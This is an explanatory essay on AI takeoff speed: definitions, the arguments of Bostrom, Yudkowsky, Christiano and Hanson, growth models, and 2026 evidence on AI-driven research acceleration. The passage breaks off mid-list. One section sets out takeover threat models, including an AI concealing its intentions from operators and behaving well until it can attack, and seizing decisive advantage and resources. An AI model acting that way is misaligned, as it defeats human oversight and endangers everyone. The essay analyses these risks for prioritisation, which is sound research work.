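# How arguments about the speed of AI takeoff should affect AI risk priorities

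## What is AI takeoff, and why does its speed matter for risk?

AI takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable than people. A takeoff is sudden (many writers say fast or hard) if it lasts months or less, and gradual (slow or soft) if it lasts years or longer. The debate about takeoff speed has relied mostly on analogies and simple models. Much of the early writing about catastrophic risk from AI focused mainly on sudden takeoff, in which a machine passes human ability and becomes far more capable before anyone can respond.

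Some people come to find this implausible. They then have to decide whether to worry less about superhuman AI, given that they don't expect it to appear suddenly, and whether to give their money or working hours to something else, such as pandemics or the harms that AI already does. The answer depends on how much of the danger came from suddenness. It also depends on exactly what they have stopped believing, because "sudden" covers several claims.

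### Jumps, speed and concentration

Someone who expects AI to arrive suddenly may mean that its capability will jump far above the earlier trend, that the whole transition will take little calendar time, or that one project will pull ahead of the others.

A discontinuity is a jump in progress above the previous trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures these jumps by how many years sooner the progress arrived than it would have on the old trend. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of 100 years or more as large. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also from AI Impacts, estimates that chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years of earlier progress in 2007, which is visible on a graph but well short of a moderate discontinuity.

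Takeoff speed is how much calendar time takeoff takes, and progress can be fast without a discontinuous jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output, which roughly fits a single accelerating curve over ten thousand years, yet the Industrial Revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia.

Concentration is about who has the capability. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated "foom", their word for a local explosion in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world. Even reference works merge concentration with the idea of a jump. For example, the wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined.

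Martin and Eth treat the claims separately in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* when summarising the views of Yudkowsky, Hanson, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and a generic sceptic. They also ask whether each view includes an intelligence explosion, meaning self-reinforcing acceleration that arises when AI improves its own ability to improve AI.

| View | Intelligence explosion? | Jump around human level? | Economic growth afterwards | Capability spread over many systems? |
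|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | No |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Output doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Output doubles over years or longer | Yes |

Hanson describes an economy that doubles within weeks or months, but without a sudden jump, an intelligence explosion or a single winner. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Readers who accept his view have reason to worry less about a single runaway machine, but not to expect a calm decade.

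Sources disagree about whether one project can pull ahead without a sudden jump in capability. AI Impacts suggests that a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough of a lead to impose one's will on everyone else, arguably requires a large discontinuity. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* credits the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo with scenarios that have the advantage without the discontinuity. This seems coherent because, if progress is fast enough, a lead of a few months is a large gap in ability even when progress is smooth.

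### Three yardsticks

The classic measure of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is the clock time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence 6*, her notes on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace gives the bands as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The moderate band is wide enough to include both a three-month takeoff, which most people would call sudden, and a five-year one, which they would not. It is also hard to say when the clock should start and stop, and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls both end points "very slippery" in *Planned Obsolescence*.

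Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines takeoff speed by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles in any one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the 3% that Christiano uses as the ordinary rate. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve an unprecedented economic boom, and a one-year doubling may follow it.

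Statisticians already measure economic output, which makes it a convenient gauge of takeoff speed, but it may react late. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows steadily but stays small relative to the rest of the economy until shortly before it dominates. Output would then jump even though the technology had developed slowly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that capability could advance rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it, in which case Bostrom's clock and Christiano's test would give different answers. Yudkowsky expects something like this. His main forecast in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange, is economic growth of about 5% a year until the world abruptly ends.

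Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in these fields, say in 2028. On the fast view, AI speeds up AI research through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months, after which centuries' worth of technology follows in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, this feedback loop is complete only once machines have also automated the physical side of making AI, so the acceleration is more gradual and visible earlier. Even in Cotra's slow version, the world becomes unrecognisable "within a matter of years" of science being automated.

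The same forecast can describe a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on which period is measured. Tom Davidson, whose model tracks computing power and the automation of research, expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's best guess is that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless humanity chooses to go slower. Economists tracking jobs would therefore see a gradual takeoff, while Bostrom's definition, which starts at human-level AI, would count only the final months.

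### The classic argument from suddenness

The idea behind a sudden takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either peter out or "go FOOM", because gradual improvement would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the loop as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence.

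Bostrom put the mechanism into an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because the field would attract more money and talent, and then because the AI would do more and more of the work. He called the point at which the AI becomes the main source of further improvement the crossover. After that, the speed of growth depends on recalcitrance. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. With the same growth in effort, intelligence grows faster than exponentially if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

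Grace illustrates how far an ordinary organisation is from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come about 1.0005 times as fast. Grace doubts Bostrom's argument because it needs either explosive growth before crossover or a crossover that is already close. Christiano similarly objects that a weaker AI would also improve itself, though more slowly, and would change the world first.

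The argument that a fast rise in intelligence would lead to catastrophe needs several more steps, the first of which concerns power. The philosopher John Danaher, reconstructing Bostrom's case on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2014), begins with the thesis that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by being first. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states the premise more starkly, saying that the machine would have the means to take control of any resource on Earth, including people. Bostrom adds that intelligence does not determine goals, so a very able machine need not be benevolent. He also argues that a wide range of goals would give it reason to gather resources and resist interference.

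The argument also implies that people could not rely on trial and error. Engineers normally find out why a design failed and improve the next one. That works only if people can try again after a failure, and they could not if the system that failed had a decisive advantage over them.

There might also be no small failures to serve as a warning. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky compares an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its acts from its operators with one that can hide everything. The weaker AI has reason to behave well because its operators would catch it if it didn't, while the stronger one can attack. The operators might therefore see only good behavior until it is too late to stop the AI. As Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." In a fast takeoff, then, humanity's fate depends on preparations already in place, so people must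 solve the safety problem before they build the AI.

Dropping the assumption of a sudden takeoff weakens some of these steps more than others. A short takeoff makes it easier for one project to get too far ahead for others to catch up, and it leaves no time to fix mistakes. Concealment depends less on speed. A system with reason to behave well for ten days could have the same reason for ten years, although a decade would give investigators far more chances to discover what it was hiding. Later arguments for AI risk do not rely on a sudden takeoff at all.

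### How speed divides people on policy

Cotra thinks most current disagreement about AI policy comes from disagreement about takeoff speed. Ten years ago, people argued about whether human-level AI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even many who are relaxed about the risk expect it within ten years, but Cotra suspects they also expect it to change the physical world very slowly, or hardly at all.

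Disagreements about risk follow from these different expectations about speed. The first country to build such AI could probably dominate the others if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons. Hostile AI would be far more able to wipe out humanity if it could easily design a plague, and machines that keep it running without us. On the fast view, slowing down might give people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives. All of this sounds absurd to someone who expects AI to add half a percentage point to economic growth.

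Cotra suspects this but doesn't base it on a survey, and Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreement differently. They treat how fast capability grows and how fast it spreads through the economy as separate disputes, and add a third about whether current methods can reach human-level AI at all. The difference is partly one of definition, because measuring takeoff by physical technology counts some of the spread as takeoff. But it matters to anyone who has just changed their mind, because an argument that factories and regulators will slow AI's effects on the economy gives little evidence about how fast capability could grow inside a laboratory.

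Speed also changes what people can usefully do beforehand. Christiano pictures the last steps toward powerful AI in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while believers in a fast takeoff picture a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive advantage. The post *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* argues that if takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the people already worried will have to do most of the safety research themselves. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear earlier in commercial systems that don't threaten anyone's survival, and other people have their own reasons to fix them.

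### From a belief to a priority

Prioritisation means deciding where the next unit of money, work or political attention should go. A view about takeoff informs that decision but does not settle it. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because they differ in their aims, options or tolerance for risk.

People who expect a gradual takeoff rarely rule out a sudden one. Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

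A project's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence, or probability, assigned to it. For example, if a reader's credence in a sudden takeoff falls from 30% to 10% and nothing else changes, the expected value of a research project that would help only if takeoff is sudden falls by two thirds.

That alone is not a reason to drop the project. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, which addresses a parallel question about when human-level AI will arrive, multiplies the probability of each scenario by the good that work could do in that scenario. The relevant good is marginal value, meaning what one more unit of money or work would add, given what others are already doing. If three people work on the project and three thousand on the alternative, the next researcher may still do more good on the project, even at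 a third of its former value.

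## Why might a sudden takeoff be implausible?

Most doubts about a sudden takeoff rest on one of four arguments. Hanson argues that innovation comes in many small pieces, and Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that intelligence gets harder to increase as it grows. Other writers add that AI research needs computing power and experiments as well as clever researchers.

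These arguments count against different claims. Hanson's and Christiano's are mainly about whether capability will jump and whether one project will get far ahead, so someone can accept both and still expect the whole transition to take a few months. The arguments from diminishing returns and bottlenecks are about how fast the transition will be. Several economists estimated these effects in 2026, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

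### Many small innovations

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company called UberTool pitching to investors. UberTool claims to have found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep them to itself until they are far better than anyone else's, then take over one industry after another. Hanson doubted that anyone should invest, because people have always used tools to make better tools, and the gains have mostly spread through the economy instead of staying in one firm.

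Hanson's real-life comparison was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built the mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help the team build still better ones. The ideas were very good, but mostly other people turned them into products, and Engelbart's team never dominated the industry.

These examples illustrate a general claim that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, each useful in particular settings. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar. In his view, a capable mind has many good tools and a lot of knowledge, so no single insight would make an ordinary AI system vastly better at everything. A project that finds one improvement gains a small lead, and its rivals copy the improvement, buy it or find a substitute before the lead grows large. If Hanson is right, both a jump and a runaway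 project are unlikely.

Defenders of foom reply that intelligence may have a simpler core. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. Machine learning has also produced some very general improvements. One example, given by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its inventors wanted better machine translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images.

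Patel's own findings partly support Hanson, though. Patel's team compared how much the public training datasets and the model designs of 2019 to 2026 contributed to progress in pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. The datasets contributed more, and they had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter data and generate synthetic text. That looks more like an accumulation of small improvements than one big insight.

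Patel, however, argues that because the people who made these improvements were machine-learning researchers with no special expertise in other fields, an AI that could do their job could make such improvements too. Small innovations can add up very quickly if millions of copies of an AI are looking for them. Hanson's argument is therefore little reassurance about speed, especially since Hanson himself forecasts an economy that doubles within weeks or months.

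### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that competition makes a sudden takeoff unlikely. Many people are trying to build AI that does valuable work, and a slightly less capable version of any such system is usually easier to build. Someone will therefore build the weaker version earlier and use it, which brings in money and speeds up further research. By the time a very powerful system arrives, its predecessors will have already changed the world, and its advantage over the next-best system will be small.

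Weaker systems would also have already made the easy gains from self-improvement that the classic story of sudden takeoff attributes to the first superhuman machine.

Christiano thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in what evolution favoured could have a huge effect on that ability. AI developers aim for useful abilities all along, so there should be fewer large gains left for them to find by accident.

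Yudkowsky's counterexample is the board game Go. Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. Christiano responds that Go was not a competitive industry. Where large companies already compete for small advantages, someone has usually already taken the intermediate steps. His argument is therefore stronger for general-purpose language models, on which companies spend many billions of dollars, than for a neglected approach that turns out to work.

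The argument against a sudden takeoff is weaker if self-improvement has a threshold. A lump of uranium slightly below critical mass does not produce a slightly smaller nuclear explosion. Similarly, AI systems just below the threshold could be valuable and widely used without giving people much idea of what comes next.

Even without a threshold, the argument does not set a minimum time between one version and the next. A slightly worse version can come just three weeks earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon. This prediction is consistent with the argument, which was about jumps.

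### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed people. This would require rapid growth over a long period, which Thorstad thinks is unlikely given experience with other technologies. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later progress takes more work. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

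Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power often produce modest increases in performance. The standard example is chess, where exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear growth in the ratings of chess programs. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy suggests that designing machines may be like chess in this way. If the rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000 on some scale would improve only three times as fast as a machine with an intelligence of 10. Intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than linearly.

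One problem with the chess example is the choice of scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The same history can therefore show diminishing returns on one scale and steady exponential progress on another, and it isn't obvious which scale is right for intelligence.

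A more important reply is that diminishing returns do not necessarily slow progress. Chip density kept doubling for decades, even though each doubling was harder, because the industry kept hiring more researchers. In an intelligence explosion, better AI would supply the extra researchers. The pace of progress would then depend on whether this workforce grew fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty.

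### The growth model

Economists can express this contest in a short equation. The usual starting point is a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI research it usually means efficiency, or how much research work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is.
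- λ (lambda) is the benefit of having more researchers at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower value means that they duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas become harder to find. The higher it is, the more the progress made so far slows further progress.

If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

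dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β and k = δC^λ

When computing power is fixed, k is constant and the type of growth depends on r. Growth is exponential if r is 1, slower than exponential if r is below 1, and faster if r is above 1. Progress is therefore faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β, so that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.5. The AI researchers do not get in each other's way, and ideas become harder to find only slowly. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and in the equation A rises to infinity at a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r = 0.5. Researchers duplicate a lot of work and ideas run out faster, so A keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential.

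The table uses illustrative numbers to show how far these cases diverge. In every column, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100% a year.

| Time | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 years | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | No finite value |

The columns look similar for the first few months, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early measurements. How far r is above 1 also matters. With the same starting rate, r = 1.05 puts the asymptote 20 years away instead of two. A feedback loop that barely crosses the threshold would look like ordinary exponential growth for years, which partly answers the worry about uranium.

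Critics of fast self-improvement can state their case in terms of λ and β. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more loss and repetition as developers put more computing power and more agents (AI systems that work on their own) onto a problem, which amounts to a low λ. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that understanding intelligence gets harder as science advances, which amounts to a high β.

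The published estimates do not settle which case is closer to the truth. They mostly report a different ratio, also often written r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Its threshold is also 1, but its values differ. For example, λ = 1 and β = 0.5 give a ratio of 2, not 1.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The estimate for chess, the favourite example of sceptics, is below the threshold but uncertain enough to allow a value above 1. Language models, whose estimate is above the threshold, are closer to the technology in question.

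### Fast growth without an asymptote

The asymptote in this model depends on the assumption that every tiny improvement instantly speeds up the next. Real AI research does not meet this assumption, because an AI system has to design a successor and someone has to train that successor before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

Ord therefore models the process as a series of steps. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A and takes a certain time. For A to pass every finite level before some fixed date, infinitely many cycles would have to finish before that date, which is possible only if the cycles shorten so quickly that their total length stays finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings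 fit into four years.

An asymptote requires the cycles to shrink fast enough that their total length stays finite. If the second cycle takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total grows without limit. Any minimum cycle time would also rule out an asymptote, however much each cycle achieved, and Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model can take seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

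Growth could still be fast. Suppose that every cycle takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, all within fifteen months. It never reaches infinity, but it grows much faster than exponentially. In Jones-style models with r above 1, faster-than-exponential growth always ends in an asymptote, but Ord finds that once cycles take time, faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote is the normal case.

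Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects infinite growth, so ruling it out does little to weaken the case for a sudden takeoff. Ord's more realistic picture begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, research cycles shorten and growth accelerates. Once the cycles can shrink no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it eventually levels off. Ord also points out that a simple tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into a year.

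### Computing power, experiments and everything else

Automating part of a job may not speed up the whole of it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, applies this to programming at AI companies. If a team spends half its time on work other than coding, and AI cannot speed up that work, even instant coding would only double the team's output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling. How much this limit matters depends on how much of the other work AI can also learn to do.

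The need to run experiments is harder to avoid, because a million AI researchers who share the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers two versions of this objection, that researchers may need rapidly growing computing power to discover better algorithms and that training each new system takes time.

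If research labour cannot replace computing power, a software explosion would stall for lack of chips. The usual reply is that better software gets more out of the same chips and that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Economists have not established how easily labour can replace computing power. The estimates Tadepalli cites range from not at all to quite easily.

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to examine how much choosing better experiments can help. An agent tests one hypothesis at a time. Its intelligence determines how often it picks the most productive one available instead of choosing at random, but every test takes the same time regardless of the agent's intelligence. If a tenth of the available hypotheses are productive, an agent that picks the most productive one 90%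 of the time finds a productive hypothesis about 4.8 times as fast as an agent that does so 10% of the time. The advantage can approach nine times when productive hypotheses are very rare, but it can't exceed that.

The time needed to finish then depends mostly on how long each test takes. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took 902 units of time in Luuk's physical setting, where each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 in the digital one, where each test took one. This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could invent new physical technology in days. It is a weaker argument against rapid progress in AI software, where many tests are digital, and Luuk says that these bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital fields. The ceiling of nine also comes from how the model defines intelligence, and it would not apply to an agent that could invent a faster test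 or think of a hypothesis that was not on the list.

Bottlenecks outside the laboratory slow economic growth, even if AI capabilities advance quickly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is under way and will continue. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. At that rate, output would take roughly 14 to 18 years to double, which would not meet Christiano's test even for a slow takeoff, however quickly AI became superhuman.

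A shortage of chips may slow everyone down, but if computing power is what limits progress, the companies that own most of it have an advantage that rivals cannot copy. Bottlenecks therefore make a rapid takeoff less likely, while giving some reason to expect capability to be concentrated in those companies.

### What researchers found in 2026

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu and colleagues, 2026), which represents each step in the loop by the percentage change that results from a 1% change in the step before. Multiplying these numbers gives the loop's strength, which in a simple loop has to reach 1 for the process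 to sustain itself. For example, if 1% better AI raised research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output improved AI by 0.4%, the loop's strength would be 0.2, a fifth of the strength needed.

Wu and colleagues also conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Naam adds that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. In November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that the cost of each unit of progress is rising. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

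Tadepalli's result looks more favourable to an explosion. Tadepalli asks whether software progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, since no number of first-year students could do the work of a leading AI scientist. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

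For an explosion to happen, AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at some tasks while everyone waits for people to finish the rest. The same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves, and there are no additional AI workers to do them. Tadepalli calculates a ratio for each kind of improvement, and both ratios have to be above 1.

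Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Combined with data on how long tasks take, this suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After Tadepalli removes the part of this progress that came from more computing power, the central estimate for the capability ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold.

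Efficiency is much closer to the threshold for an explosion. It has grown by about 2.5 times a year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown by about 2.4 times, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Reducing that ratio by 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of them, and in another 37% capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not.

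Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and should not be read as the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency growth, for example, differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model omits the computing power needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make it more likely.

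The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

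The main measurement behind this is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

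METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but regards this as very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can see little of the reasoning behind the estimate. The 80% figure therefore deserves less weight than the measured rise in scores.

### Why the findings can all be true

Progress can speed up even as each unit of it takes more research effort. Suppose each unit takes twice as much effort as a year ago, but total effort, including the work done by AI, has quadrupled. Progress is then twice as fast. In this case, Garicano and Imas would find that each unit takes more effort, while METR would find that progress is faster.

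A doubling of speed also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. METR measured the pace at a growing company, while Tadepalli asks what would happen if the number of chips and people stopped growing. An explosion requires the speed to keep rising because of the progress already made. If AI assistance made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating.

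Naam's estimate and Tadepalli's differ partly because they concern different stages. A loop can be weak today because people still do most of the essential work, then become much stronger as AI takes over more of it. Tadepalli's condition describes where the process would eventually lead if recent rates of improvement continued. Wu and colleagues' finding that the loops are weak but strengthening fits both.

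Naam treats the present gap as a reason not to expect a sudden explosion soon, which is reasonable if the feedback loop strengthens slowly. Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's November measurements count against that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR as having seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, a bottleneck that would prevent a tenfold speed-up might not be visible when the speed-up is only twofold.

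### Can AI take over the remaining research?

How much stronger the loop becomes depends largely on whether AI can do the research that people still do. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel thinks this would produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field soon afterwards.

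One reader replied that people who use AI in ordinary jobs see nothing like this. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than people at most work, partly because they are poor at learning on the job. But AI research, like mathematics, is unusually easy to check. A system can try an idea, measure the result and try again. So AI could improve rapidly at AI research while still being unable to replace a video editor, and the resulting systems would then be better at everything else.

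A stronger objection is that someone first has to define what counts as better. Much of the difficulty in building general AI is turning vague goals into measurements that a system can't exploit. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

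Patel is probably right that such tests would detect large advances, but a system optimised for them might not gain every ability that matters. Wu and colleagues allow for this possibility by separating narrow progress on AI research benchmarks from broader progress on economically valuable tasks. Ord warns that performance may level off where no one can check answers automatically. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't resolve the question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that public models' abilities in this area are getting harder to measure.

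### The routes that remain open

These arguments most weaken the oldest picture of a sudden takeoff, in which a small team has one great insight and its machine overtakes the world in days. Hanson gives reasons to doubt that one insight would be enough, and Christiano gives reasons to expect the machine to have close rivals and useful predecessors. Luuk's point that experiments are slow makes it hard to see how the machine could develop radically new physical technology in that time.

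These arguments are much weaker against a takeoff in which a leading company automates its research and makes a year's progress every month through thousands of small improvements. Diminishing returns and a shortage of computing power could still prevent this, but the evidence for both is mixed. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold.

AI could also improve AI through hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the software loop from loops in which AI designs better chips or helps to build more of them. Those loops would relieve the shortage of computing power, but they would probably take longer because they depend on factories and equipment. A software explosion that stalled for lack of chips could resume when more became available.

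Better data will narrow the range of possibilities but may not settle in advance whether takeoff will be sudden. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about how the returns will change later. Near the threshold for an explosion, small differences in those returns lead to very different futures, and the available measurements are too noisy to detect them. The arguments are good reasons to think a sudden takeoff less likely, but none of them rules it out.

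## How far should a persuasive argument lower the probability?

Suppose one of these arguments persuades a reader, and a sudden takeoff would have only a 1% chance if the argument were sound. The reader shouldn't adopt 1% as their own probability, because persuasive arguments are sometimes wrong. They should lower their probability, but usually by less than the argument implies.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

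Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what someone should believe after reading a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. The reader has to estimate the rest. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation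 than a one-in-a-billion accident.

The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without anyone retracting it.

They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

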